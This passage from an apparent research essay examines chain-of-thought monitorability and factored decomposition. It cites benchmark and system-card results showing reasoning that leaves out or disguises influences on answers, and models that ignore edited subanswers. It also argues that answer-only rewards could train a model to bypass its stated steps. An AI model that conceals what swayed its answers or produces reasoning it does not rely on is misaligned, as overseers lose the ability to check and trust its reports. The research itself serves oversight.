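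This gives some support to the 2023 advice to consider a smaller model, and it removes one objection because the comparison holds ability roughly constant. The swap is for people who would otherwise run the large model at low effort, since smaller models may be unable to match its best work. OpenAI also trained each size only once, and the medium-sized model was far from the trend. The comparison measured ability only on math, science and coding, which are close to what the models had trained on.

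### More capable models and GPT-6 Astra

*MonitorBench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that monitorability was lower in more capable models. The benchmark has 1,514 test cases across 19 tasks, each built around a factor that should decide the model's answer. Closed models, whose weights are private, generally scored lower than open ones.

This is the opposite of the pattern in Young's table, where more accurate models disclosed more. Young tested only open models. If the closed models in the benchmark are also the more capable ones, some of the apparent effect of capability could come from how developers train closed models or how much of the reasoning outsiders can see. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on long simulated cybersecurity tasks through the customer interface, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing.

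Wang and colleagues also found that monitorability was higher when a model had to work through the deciding factor to reach its answer. Under stress tests, scores fell by as much as 30% on some tasks that didn't require such reasoning. This fits Korbak and colleagues' distinction between necessity and propensity. A model can use a hint in plain view without reasoning about it, so whether the hint appears in the text depends mainly on the model's propensity to mention it.

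OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra shows the clearest change between two generations, comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter chains that leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also wrote empty or nearly empty chains more often. At medium effort, Astra's reasoning was much shorter than Sol's, and it scored lower on almost every test.

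Length doesn't fully explain why Astra was harder to monitor, because the problem persisted on a test involving destructive actions and a set of health questions when OpenAI compared chains of equal length. In the health questions, the cue was a patient's opinion. It shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical case for them. This is worse for an overseer than an empty chain, because the overseer can at least see that an empty chain contains nothing to check.

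Astra's final responses to the health questions mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. Across the suite, monitors that saw only actions and responses did better on Astra than on Sol, though OpenAI attributed some of that to flaws in the tests. Monitors that also saw the reasoning did worse on Astra at most lengths, so the extra openness in its responses didn't make up for what was missing from its reasoning.

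Monitoring still seems to work when a task requires a long chain of thought. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve math problems while doing coding work, using problems that took Astra at least 1,000 tokens of output. A monitor that had the full record and was looking for unrelated math detected it every time. OpenAI infers, partly from this result, that evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

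OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misaligned behavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. This probably means that Astra misbehaves less. But if the flags came from a monitor that reads the reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less of its misbehavior.

### What separate contexts can keep out

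Hint tests measure whether an overseer can learn of an influence after it has swayed an answer. Factored decomposition is meant to keep the influence from reaching some of the steps. In 2023, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy less than half as much with factored decomposition as with an ordinary chain of thought.

Part of this protection doesn't depend on the model's size or on how much it can do without writing out its reasoning, because a model that answers a subquestion in a fresh context can't respond to a cue that isn't there. Nobody has to know what the cue is, since the separate context excludes whatever the subquestion leaves out. A monitor, by contrast, has to find signs of the influence in the text. This is an inference from the design, and it holds only if the subquestions don't carry the cue.

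Subquestions could carry a planted hint in several ways. Suppose a model is asked whether The Shins formed before Paramore, and the prompt mentions a professor who says no. The subquestion "When did Paramore form?" contains no trace of the professor's view. "What evidence is there that Paramore formed first?" doesn't mention the professor either, but it favors the professor's answer. A more capable model might pass on more of the hint. Some of the improvement in 2023 probably came from badly written subquestions that left out the user's views, and a model that writes fuller ones could copy the hint along with the facts. An experimenter could search the subquestions for the hint, but would need to read more closely to detect a slanted question.

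Separate contexts also don't reduce a bias the model acquired in training, because the same model answers in every context.

The model still sees the cue when it writes the subquestions and combines the subanswers, so the cue could lead it to slant its questions or give a final answer that contradicts accurate subanswers. In the second case, an overseer would see true statements followed by an answer based on the cue, much like the independent-looking reasoning in Astra's health answers.

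Disclosure rates would be a misleading way to compare ordinary chain of thought with factored decomposition. In factored decomposition, the subanswers can't mention a cue that their contexts never contained, and in the 2023 procedure the model gave its final answer without explaining it. Suppose a cue sways 40 of 100 answers with ordinary chain of thought, and the reasoning mentions it in 30 of them. The disclosure rate is 75%, and ten influences are hidden. If the cue sways only eight answers with factored decomposition and the record mentions it in none of them, the disclosure rate is zero, but only eight influences are hidden. A fair comparison would count hidden influences per 100 questions.

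A follow-up question might still reveal some of those eight. OpenAI found that a model was easier to monitor when it was asked one, such as whether it had made meaningful use of a hint. The gain was larger when the monitor could read the reasoning behind the reply as well as the reply. An overseer could ask the same question after the subanswers have been combined, while the cue is still in the context. Nobody appears to have tried this with decomposition, or to have compared decomposition with the other way of using the extra computation, letting a smaller model reason for longer.

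## Checking whether the final answer really uses the subanswers

Keeping a hint away from the subanswers protects the final answer only if the final answer depends on them. The 2023 procedure doesn't enforce this dependence, and a model can bypass the subanswers at any of the three stages. Nobody appears to have edited the subanswers of factored decomposition in a current model and checked whether the final answer changes. The closest evidence comes from twelve open models whose final answers usually agreed with their written steps but often stayed the same when researchers changed those steps.

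### Ways around the subanswers

At the first stage, the model can choose subquestions to suit an answer it already has. This does little harm in the Shins example, because the dates are true and settle the question. It does more harm when the evidence points both ways. A model that has already decided against a loan application could ask only about missed payments. Every subanswer would be accurate and the refusal would follow from them, but the overseer wouldn't see why the model had asked only those questions.

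In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) tried their own version of factored decomposition on questions where this could easily happen. One question describes two women on a conference panel, one of them in a wheelchair, and asks which of them knew her material, though the text doesn't give enough information to tell. Luo and colleagues changed each piece of information in turn, measured how far the answers shifted, and compared that with how often the explanations cited it as a reason. In ordinary answers from Qwen3.5 27B to 100 such questions, they counted 12 influences that were much stronger than the explanations implied. Factored decomposition didn't reduce that number.

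Decomposition brought stated and actual influence slightly closer together overall. Their correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.83, 0.73 to 0.78 and 0.62 to 0.72 in the three models tested, though the intervals overlap. Luo and colleagues point out that a hidden influence can enter both when the model chooses its subquestions and when it answers them, and these results don't separate the two. Luo and colleagues also didn't cut or corrupt any subanswers, so they did not repeat the 2023 experiment.

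At the middle stage, the model may guess the original question from a subquestion. The 2023 instructions made this more likely by requiring the model to make every subquestion self-contained and to quote passages from the question in full. In one published sample, the question is which of two blocks with unequal mass will speed up more under the same force. The last subquestion repeats that question and adds a mention of Newton's second law. The final answer may well depend on that subanswer, and would then pass a test of reliance. But the subanswer is close to a direct answer to the original question, so the overseer learns very little from it.

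At recomposition, the model can answer the original question without using the subanswers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues told the model to defer to the subanswers, but other designs encourage it to correct them. The final-stage prompt in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) gives the model the problem and the solutions to its parts, and allows it to fix any mistakes it finds in those solutions. This is sensible if the goal is correct answers, but it means that when a final answer contradicts the subanswers, the model may have either corrected them or ignored them, and an overseer has to work out which.

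### Replacing a true subanswer with a false one

The simplest check on the last stage is to change a subanswer and run recomposition again. In the Shins example, the subanswers are 1996 for The Shins and 2004 for Paramore, and the answer is yes. Suppose an experimenter changes 2004 to 1994. The subanswers now imply no, and the model could respond in several ways:

- It answers no. The answer has followed the false date, which is evidence of reliance even though the answer is wrong.
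- It answers yes and writes that Paramore formed in 2004, so the date it was given must be a mistake. This doesn't count against reliance in the way that matters to an overseer. The model took account of the subanswer, and anyone reading the text can see where it departed from it and why. It does show that the model could answer without that subanswer.
- It answers yes and gives no explanation. This counts against reliance. The overseer is left with subanswers that support no above an answer of yes.

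Dates work well here because the model can't produce the answer by copying one of them. In the Michael Jackson example, where the only subquestion is the original question, the model can just copy the subanswer. Some answers will change by chance, so the experimenter should also try an edit that shouldn't matter, such as changing 2004 to 2005, and see how often the answer still changes.

The scoring should separate open corrections from silent ones. For example, across 100 questions that each have a subanswer replaced with a false one, a model might follow the false subanswer in 60, openly flag a conflict in 25 and silently give its original answer in 15. Counting only changed answers gives a score of 60%, while leaving out the flagged cases gives 60 out of 75, or 80%.

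In the 2023 recomposition format, the experimenters wrote the beginning of the reply, up to the words "the correct answer is choice", and the model only had to fill in the letter. The model therefore could not mention any correction it made at that stage.

The model kept decomposing after the false subanswer, so a correction could still appear before the final answer. In one published sample, the question was how to describe a shoe changing form at a certain heat level. The right choice was the melting range of the shoe, and the experimenters replaced the subanswer supporting it with a false one. The model then wrote an extra subquestion that described the situation again and listed all the choices. The reply was "The melting range, or none of these", and the model chose the melting range.

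The test counted this as an unchanged answer, and so as evidence against reliance on the subanswers. But the final choice agrees with one half of the last subanswer. The extra subquestion seems to have contained enough of the original question for the model to solve it again in a fresh context. If this was a bypass, it happened at the middle stage and left visible evidence.

In another sample, the question was whether spiders can help eggplant farmers control parasites. Given a false subanswer that spiders don't eat such pests, the model changed its answer from yes to no, so its answer did depend on that subanswer. When several subanswers support the same conclusion, changing one may rightly make no difference, so the test needs questions where the edit clearly implies a new answer.

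### What twelve models did with edited steps

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) chose four tasks for that reason. In each, a fixed rule turns the written steps into the final answer, so any edit to the steps determines what the correct final answer should be. The task closest to question decomposition is fact-checking, where the model answers yes-or-no questions about a claim and then gives a verdict. In the other three, the model fills in a marking scheme for a chemistry answer and gives a grade, writes a query to check a statement against a table, or traces a short program line by line and predicts its output.

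The researchers edited the steps and asked the models for the final answer again, with the original input still in the prompt. This setup resembles recomposition, although the models had written their steps in a single context, as in CoT decomposition. All twelve models were open, and the Qwen3 models ran with thinking mode off.

An answer can fail to match the edited steps because the model wasn't applying the rule properly even before the edit. The table therefore covers only cases where the answer matched the model's own steps before the edit, and gives the percentage of those where the answer also matched the edited steps. The percentages are calculated from the published scores.

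| Qwen3 model | Grading chemistry answers | Fact-checking | Predicting program output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 39 | 78 | 50 |
| 4B | 74 | 77 | 33 |
| 8B | 83 | 43 | 55 |
| 14B | 82 | 53 | 41 |
| 32B | 88 | 59 | 36 |
| 235B | 84 | 22 | 22 |

In grading, larger Qwen3 models followed edited marking schemes more often, but the largest model usually ignored edits in fact-checking and program tracing. Results on the table task were closer to those for grading, and the two largest models followed the edits in more than 80% of cases.

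Somov and colleagues connect this to how well models do without the steps. Averaged over the models, accuracy without written steps was 82% in fact-checking but 27% in grading, where the model has to add up the marks. A model that can judge the claim directly can reach the verdict without relying on the steps. For program tracing, they suggest that better coding ability lets a model compute the output from the program itself.

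The explanation is plausible, but the trend with size comes from one model family. Llama 3.1 70B followed the edits in 73% of cases in fact-checking and 72% in program tracing, more than the 8B model in both. The lowest fact-checking figure, Qwen3 235B's 22%, is also odd because the model's verdict matched its own subanswers in only 45% of cases before anyone edited them, so the figure is based on about 80 claims. Either the model was already overriding its subanswers or something else went wrong, such as the format of its replies.

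These results also differ from those of the box experiment, where the 14B Qwen3 assistant almost always followed Xin's edits. In program tracing, a Qwen3 model of the same size followed edits in 41% of cases. Xin's model had to write the remaining swaps after the edit, and it couldn't do long box problems without writing. Somov and colleagues asked for the final output with the whole program still available. Recomposition is more like the program-tracing task, so Xin's high rates may not carry over to it.

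Stronger instructions didn't reliably help. In one prompt, the researchers told the model that someone might have changed the steps and that it should give them priority. In another, they called the steps the most authoritative evidence, even where the steps contradicted common sense. Under the strongest wording, Qwen3 8B's answer matched the steps both before and after the edit in 63% of grading cases, up from 52%, but in 21% of fact-checking cases, down from 31%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share fell in grading and rose in fact-checking. So wording like that of the 2023 prompt isn't a reliable way to make another model use its subanswers.

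Training on examples of following edited steps worked better in some tasks. It raised Qwen3 8B's grading figure from 52% to 73%. In fact-checking, the same training raised accuracy from 63% to 92% and agreement between the verdict and the unedited subanswers from 72% to 93%. But the share that also followed the edits stayed at about 30%. An overseer who checked only whether the verdict fitted the subanswers would have concluded that the training worked very well.

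Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This makes it harder to improve a final answer by correcting a wrong subanswer. Part of the reason may be that the model had already gone wrong in the cases that needed correction, and whatever misled it was still in the input.

### The dilemma about bypassing

These results support one half of a more general argument against decomposition. The full argument is inferred from how the procedure works, and nobody has tested it on factored decomposition.

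If the whole question is within the model's no-CoT ability, the model can answer it at recomposition without using the subanswers, and nothing in the procedure prevents this. If the question is beyond that ability, the model needs written steps, but it would also have to rely on them in an ordinary chain of thought. In the box experiment, models relied heavily on ordinary written steps for problems they couldn't do directly. Decomposition therefore seems unnecessary for making the model use its reasoning on these harder questions.

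The first half shows only that a model can bypass the subanswers. The model in the 2023 experiment could answer most of the questions directly, yet it changed its answer much more often when a decomposition was corrupted than when an ordinary chain of thought was. Even allowing for the flaws in that test, decomposition may make a model more likely to use what it has written. The procedure doesn't guarantee this, so an overseer has to measure it again for each new model.

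The second half wrongly assumes that needing the written steps is enough. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) distinguishes whether the text contains enough to determine the answer (sufficiency), whether it includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer (completeness), and whether changing it changes the answer (necessity). By these definitions, a chain of thought can be necessary but incomplete. For example, a model might need to write out a long calculation but round the result according to a professor's opinion in the prompt, without mentioning the professor. Separate contexts could still help with that, even though the model would have relied on an ordinary chain of thought.

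The dilemma is strongest for questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. Many questions an overseer cares about are probably in between, such as those the model gets right 60% of the time when it answers directly.

### What separate contexts still add

Even when a model can answer the question directly, decomposition gives the overseer subanswers to check the final answer against. If the subanswers are 1996 and 2004 and the final answer is no, anyone can see that something has gone wrong without knowing how the model reached its answer. An ordinary chain of thought can also contradict its conclusion, but a hint could have influenced the whole text so that it fits the conclusion.

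The overseer can also check a subanswer by looking it up, asking a different model the subquestion, or asking the same model again in a fresh context. These checks don't prove that the final answer depended on the subanswer, but they do give the overseer independent grounds for accepting or rejecting the answer, which matters more for some purposes.

These checks and keeping hints out of the subanswers both become more useful when the model can't answer the question directly, because an error in a subanswer is then more likely to reach the final answer.

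In either case, the software that runs the procedure can record exactly what it sent to each call, and this record doesn't depend on the model being honest. If a subquestion contains no trace of the professor's opinion, the overseer knows that the opinion wasn't in that context. The record also needs to include the full replies. In the 2023 prompts, some worked examples for the middle stage included step-by-step reasoning before the result, but the list passed on to recomposition contained only the results.

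### Withholding or disguising the question

The obvious way to stop a model from answering the original question directly at the last stage is to hide the question. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did this with an ordinary chain of thought in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write reasoning from which it could then answer without seeing the question again. They compared it with a similarly trained model that could see the question throughout.

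Withholding the question made almost no difference to accuracy on three of the five tasks. On the other two, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 57.1% (school math problems) and from 68.7% to 55.5% (MMLU). Corrupting the reasoning generally harmed the model's predictions more when the question was withheld, which suggests that the model relied more on what it had written.

The remaining gap is that the model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write it into the reasoning. Viteri and colleagues argued that their model couldn't reliably do this because it needed the written steps to solve the problem. That argument gets weaker as models get better at solving problems without written steps. They also found that the reasoning helped other models, including the much weaker GPT-2, predict the answer. This is good evidence against a hidden code, as they claimed, but it doesn't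 close the gap, because an answer stated plainly in the reasoning would help other models too.

Factored decomposition is better protected here, because the contexts that produce the subanswers don't contain the whole question unless a subquestion reveals it. But the last stage can't produce an answer from two dates alone. The model would have to write an instruction during decomposition, such as "answer yes if the first year is earlier", before either date was available. The last stage would then get the instruction and the dates but no band names.

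Replacing the names in the question with placeholders does much the same thing. In recomposition, the question could be whether Band A formed before Band B, with the dates labeled to match. The model could no longer recall the answer from the names, though it might guess the names from the dates or other details. Some questions also lose information this way, because a model that sees only "Band A" can't use what it knows about the band to fill gaps in the subanswers.

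Rewriting the question can also change it by accident. *Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes a method that folds the answered parts of a question into a new, shorter question. In one failure, the original question was whether Cypress and Ajuga are both genera. After the rewriting, the model was in effect answering one of the subquestions, and its answer did not settle the original question.

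Luo and colleagues withhold only part of the question. Their method gets an answer and an explanation, has a second model remove any information not used in the explanation as a reason for the answer, and asks the shortened question in a new context. If an explanation for choosing a nurse never mentions the candidates' gender, the shortened question leaves gender out. On both Qwen models, combining this method with factored decomposition gave the highest correlations between stated and actual influence, 0.89 and 0.84, although the intervals again overlap with those for ordinary answers.

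The method depends on the second model identifying and removing the right information, and on the first model crediting the same things each time. Qwen3.5 9B often credited different things, so different runs removed different facts, and the number of hidden influences didn't fall. The last stage also still receives everything the explanation credited, so the model can bypass the subanswers if those facts are enough to answer the question.

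Jia and colleagues leave the question in place and change the training. In one version, they block the direct connection from the question to the answer while updating the model, so that the update can't strengthen that connection. In tests on models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, their methods made shortcuts more visible in the chain of thought and in some settings made models less likely to follow a wrong hint. This approach requires access to the model's weights. It also can't guarantee that the model won't bypass its reasoning, only make this less likely, because the direct connection is open again when the model is used.

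### Letting a program compute the answer

A program can ensure that the final answer depends on the subanswers, because it has no stored knowledge of The Shins to use instead. The Faithful CoT method of Lyu and colleagues (2023), as Young describes it, has a model translate a question into a formal language such as Python, then runs the result. For the band question, the code would set one variable to 1996 and another to 2004, then return whether the first is smaller. If someone changes 2004 to 1994, the program returns no every time. *Logic-LM* (2023) used the same approach for logic problems, with a solver that derives the answer from the model's translation.

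Somov and colleagues tested newer models that had to pass their steps to a program that applies the rule. In most combinations of model and task, the gap between agreement before the edit and agreement that remained after it fell below 3 percentage points. In fact-checking, the gap was at most 3 points for every model. In grading, two small models still had gaps of 18 and 26 points, apparently because they had trouble copying the marking scheme into the required form.

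The researchers conclude that much of the original problem was difficulty in applying the rule, though they think capable models were bypassing the steps in program tracing. Using the program can't show which explanation is right, because it removes both the calculation and the chance to give a different verdict. This hardly matters to an overseer deciding which procedure to use, since in either case the answer now follows from the steps the model passes on.

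But the guarantee covers only what happens after the program has its input. *Logic-LM* describes its reasoning as faithful as long as the model has formulated the problem correctly. A model biased toward agreeing with the professor could write 1994 into the code, and the program would run correctly but return the wrong answer. Luo and colleagues make the same point about the choice of program, which can depend on influences that don't appear in the code.

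Factored decomposition could fill part of this gap. The model would write the comparison before seeing any dates, separate contexts would supply the dates, and the program would combine them. A hint could still affect which comparison the model writes, but a person can read that single line. This combination is a proposal based on the two designs, and it would work only for questions with a rule that someone can state in advance. Young notes that translation into a formal language doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning. A short program can't use a list of answers about symptoms to decide whether a patient is well enough to go home unless someone fixes the weight of each symptom beforehand.

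Creswell and colleagues (2023) proposed a less rigid alternative, Selection-Inference. One call selects relevant facts from a supplied text, and another is meant to draw a conclusion from those facts alone. The second call can handle ordinary language, so the method doesn't need a formal rule, but it does need a text that contains the facts. A model that has already guessed the answer could select facts that lead to it, and the call that draws the conclusion could also use its own knowledge. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noted that neither Creswell's team nor Lyu's had explicitly measured faithfulness. For Lyu's method, this omission matters little at the last stage, where the program determines the answer, but it matters more at the stage where the model writes the code.

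## Counting the accuracy cost, and whether it shrinks as models improve

A program that computes the final answer from the subanswers will get it wrong if the subanswers are wrong. However well this last stage works, few people will use decomposition unless it gets enough questions right. In 2023, factored decomposition was 4.2 points less accurate than an ordinary chain of thought. The published results don't show how much each possible cause contributed, which matters because some causes should fade as models improve and others may not.

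### Where the accuracy goes

One cause is wrong subanswers. Suppose a question needs n subanswers, the model gets each one right with probability p, and it turns a full set of right subanswers into the right final answer with probability r. Then:

accuracy = r × pⁿ

With four subquestions and perfect recomposition (r = 1), p = 0.95 gives 81% and p = 0.99 gives 96%.

The 81% figure assumes that errors are independent, that the model needs every subanswer, and that one wrong subanswer always spoils the result. In practice, a wrong subanswer often doesn't change the final answer. If the question is whether The Shins or Paramore formed first, dating Paramore to 2005 instead of 2004 still gives The Shins. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses after an error would still be right half the time, which raises the 81% to 91%. Errors also tend to cluster on obscure subjects, and if they all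 fell on the same questions, four subanswers at 95% accuracy each would still give 95%.

The formula gives the accuracy of decomposition. Its accuracy cost is how far that falls below the accuracy of an ordinary chain of thought, whose steps can go wrong too. Suppose a model gets each of four steps right 97% of the time when it sees the whole question and 95% when it sees only a subquestion. It gets all four right 88.5% of the time in the first case and 81.5% in the second, a gap of about 7 points. If a better model makes a fifth as many errors per step in both cases, those figures rise to 97.6% and 96.1%, and the gap shrinks to about 1.6 points.

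Errors caused by lost context may not shrink in the same way. If each subquestion has a 98% chance of including all the context it needs, a model can reliably answer only about 92% of questions that are split into four parts, even if it knows every fact. A better model might write fuller subquestions, but these could also let hints through.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a formal reason to expect some loss. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in a single context, and M the messages that a divided system passes on. Since the system produces M from C, a standard result called the data processing inequality applies:

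I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Anything that predicts the answer from M could do equally well from C, by producing M first. But the inequality concerns the best possible predictor, which wouldn't need a chain of thought either, since reasoning adds no information about the answer that wasn't already in the question. Real models do much better when they write out steps, so the inequality doesn't show how much accuracy a real model will lose by dividing its work, or whether it will lose any.

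Badly chosen subquestions are another cause. The survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) warns that model-written decompositions can be unstable or suboptimal. This problem may already be shrinking, at least for factual questions. Madhwal and colleagues checked decompositions by an open model of about 70 billion parameters and found that most were usable.

Extra calls cost money and take time, and they reduce accuracy if the total amount of reasoning is fixed. They don't always increase the amount of text. In one case from *D-CORE* (2026), a small Qwen3 model used 1,616 tokens of reasoning on a tool-use task, but only 799 in total when the researchers split the task into three subtasks and gave it one at a time.

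### Two forecasts

As models improve, their subanswers should improve, so decomposition should lose less accuracy compared with an ordinary chain of thought. Their direct answers should improve too, and decomposition will then add less accuracy over answering directly. OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle suggests that direct answers will improve without special effort from developers, because ordinary pretraining already improves the reasoning that models do without writing it out.

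Both forecasts can come true at once. For example, a model might get 96% of a set of questions right directly, 97% with a chain of thought and 96% with factored decomposition. Decomposition would then be only one point less accurate than chain of thought, but no more accurate than a direct answer, so the only reason to make the extra calls would be oversight.

Both forecasts apply to a fixed set of questions. The gain could return on harder questions that a model can answer in parts but not directly.

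### What newer models lose

The most useful recent measurements come from Madhwal and colleagues. Besides asking the plain question and asking each subquestion in a separate call, they gave the model the full list of subquestions to answer in one call. Only the separate calls isolate contexts as factored decomposition does. These are average results over six question sets, with equal weight for each set:

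| Model | Accuracy on the plain question (%) | Change with subquestions in one call (points) | Change with separate calls (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | +10.7 | +14.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 24 | +11.9 | +9.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32 | +11.0 | +12.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65 | −2.9 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73 | +0.3 | −3.7 |

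The change from a gain of around 11 points to a small loss fits the second forecast, but the baseline also changes partway down the table. GPT-5.1 ran at medium reasoning effort, and the Gemini 2.5 models normally reason before answering too, so their answers to the plain question resemble answers with an ordinary chain of thought. The Llama models have no reasoning stage. The top of the table is therefore closer to comparing decomposition with direct answers, while the bottom is closer to comparing it with a chain of thought. Running GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off would show how much of the change comes from ability.

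The last two rows suggest that separate contexts still lower accuracy. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nothing on average when they answered all the subquestions in one call, but lost 3 to 4 points when they used separate calls. That is close to the 3.8-point gap between CoT decomposition and factored decomposition in 2023, though the match is partly luck because the questions are different. The one-call prompt also included worked examples, which may have helped, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally badly both ways.

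The subquestions were checked by hand and there was no recomposition stage, so the remaining explanations for the losses are wrong subanswers and lost context. Madhwal and colleagues describe one case in which a model answered the plain question correctly but couldn't supply the intermediate facts when asked for them. They suspect it reached the answer by a shortcut. An overseer who insists on decomposition would lose that correct answer, but the model couldn't support it.

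Tran and Kiela measured how much accuracy is lost by dividing the work, using the same limit on reasoning tokens whether or not the work is divided. In their main comparison, a planner splits the question into steps, workers each do one step in turn, and a final call combines the results. The workers see the original question, the whole plan and the earlier results, so their contexts aren't separated as they are in factored decomposition, and a hint in the question would reach every worker.

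With a limit of 1,000 tokens, a single model answered 41.8% of the questions correctly on average, and the divided system answered 37.9%. The gap was still 3.9 points with a limit of 10,000 tokens. At that higher limit, the gap was about 7 points for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, 4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the comparison.

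This is only weak evidence for the first forecast, because the Gemini models don't keep closely to their token limits. On one set of questions with a 1,000-token limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an average of 485 visible words of reasoning in the divided system and 273 when working alone. Tran and Kiela also tested several Gemini versions with no limit. Both methods improved with the stronger versions, but the divided system never did consistently better than the model working alone.

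Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1,175 four-step questions both as a single model and as a divided system. Only the single model was right on 124 of them, and only the divided system was right on 72. In a paired comparison, which the 2023 results don't allow, the difference is 3.7 standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. In 23 of the 124, the right answer appeared in the divided system's reasoning but not in its final answer. In most of the others, it never appeared. On this evidence, improving the last stage would have recovered less than a fifth of these 124 answers.

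If decomposition lowers accuracy, an overseer could keep the model's ordinary answer and use the decomposed one as a check. Madhwal and colleagues rejected an answer whenever the two disagreed. On the MuSiQue questions, where GPT-5.1 did worst, this detected errors better than asking the model whether it was sure. With separate calls, the F1 score, which combines the share of rejections that were justified with the share of errors caught, was 0.64 instead of 0.38. The check can't catch an error that the model makes with both methods. Averaged over all the models, it also took 6.4 calls and 5.9 times as many tokens as a plain question. And the answer the overseer accepts doesn't come from the subanswers.

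### When dividing the work helps

A task's structure can affect accuracy by far more than these few points. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of practical tasks. In financial analysis, the average success rate rose from 35% for a single agent to 63% for a team with a central coordinator. In a planning task set in Minecraft, it fell from 57% for a single agent to as low as 17% for a team whose agents couldn't communicate.

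The financial tasks split naturally, since one agent can study regulatory news while another reads company filings. The game tasks often needed only a few steps in a fixed order, such as finding a recipe, moving the materials and crafting the object. In Kim and colleagues' example, one agent looked up a recipe and another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, which left a single agent doing all the necessary work. An overseer who required subquestions for every question could cause similar waste.

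Kim and colleagues also found that teams gained less where a single agent already did well, and tended to do worse than the single agent once it succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This supports the second forecast, but 45% shouldn't be treated as a rule, because they calculated it by dividing two estimated effects, one of which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The command-line tasks were also an exception, since a single agent succeeded on only 34% of them, which should have left room for a gain, but the coordinated team succeeded on 28%. The full statistical model explained 37% of the variation in results it hadn't been fitted to.

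By Kim and colleagues' measure of overhead, the teams used 58% to 515% more computation than a single agent. Each agent began with the full task description, so the results concern the benefits of teamwork and provide little evidence about keeping contexts separate. Kim and colleagues measured success and efficiency but didn't test whether the final results depended on what the agents wrote.

Dividing the work may also help when a single context has become unreliable. Tran and Kiela damaged the reasoning text before a Qwen3 model gave its final answer. The divided system did better than the single model when they replaced 70% of the text with random tokens, but the single model stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences instead. Few ordinary questions involve anything like the random-token damage, though a very long record of an agent's work might.

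### Very small steps and repeated votes

Under the multiplication formula, a model with 99% accuracy per step has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, and the chance keeps falling as tasks get longer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, overcame this problem with very small steps and repeated votes. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks.

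A separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model, chose each move. The call received a fixed strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, and threw out replies that were too long or in the wrong format, since those were more often wrong. If each vote is right with probability p, the votes are independent and there is only one rival answer, the chance of choosing correctly is:

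1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With k = 3, the system completed every move without an error. By the same formula, k = 3 would raise the chance of getting all four subquestions right in the earlier example, where p = 0.95, from 81% to 99.9%, but it would require at least three times as many calls.

This is less likely to hold for factual subquestions. In the puzzle, the next attempt usually didn't repeat a mistake. In two runs over 10,000 sampled steps, the model never got the same step wrong twice. But a model that has learned the wrong founding date for Paramore may give the same date every time, and voting will then confirm it. Even in the puzzle, one move took 18 rounds of voting. Voting also can't supply context that a subquestion lacks, since every attempt answers the same incomplete question.

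Meyerson and colleagues separated contexts about as strictly as factored decomposition does. But they supplied the strategy, so the model never had to choose the subquestions. The solution was the list of moves, so there was no recomposition stage to bypass. An early version that also wrote its own decompositions gave promising results on multiplying large numbers. The team measured accuracy and cost, not faithfulness, though they argued that small, narrow steps would make a system easier to audit.

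### Training a model to decompose

All these systems relied on prompting. Radhakrishnan and colleagues hoped that training models to answer by decomposition would make their reasoning more faithful without making them less accurate. The result would depend on what the training rewards, and nobody appears to have tested such training with factored decomposition.

Rewarding correct final answers, the obvious choice, could teach the model to ignore its subanswers. Suppose the subanswers point to the right answer 80% of the time, but the model would be right 90% of the time if it ignored them during recomposition and answered the original question directly. Training would then push the model toward ignoring them, while the record would still show a list of subquestions. On questions the model can't answer directly, the same reward would favor using the subanswers, so the danger grows as the model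 gets better at answering without chain of thought.

The first stage could also degrade. A model rewarded only for the final answer might learn to restate the whole question as its only subquestion, since that avoids both losing context and multiplying errors. This is an inference from the procedure, but Anwar and colleagues make the related general point that training for a task need not preserve information that matters only to a monitor.

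Rewarding correct subanswers as well would help keep them accurate, but it wouldn't make the model use them. The trainer would also need to include cases with edited subanswers and reward the model for following the edits. Even that may not be enough, because when Somov and colleagues trained a model on such cases, its fact-checking became much more accurate but it followed edited subanswers no more often.

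Some training methods decompose questions without separating contexts. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model learns to write subquestions, and another receives them together with the full question. This may help the second model reason, but a hint in the full question can still influence everything that model writes.

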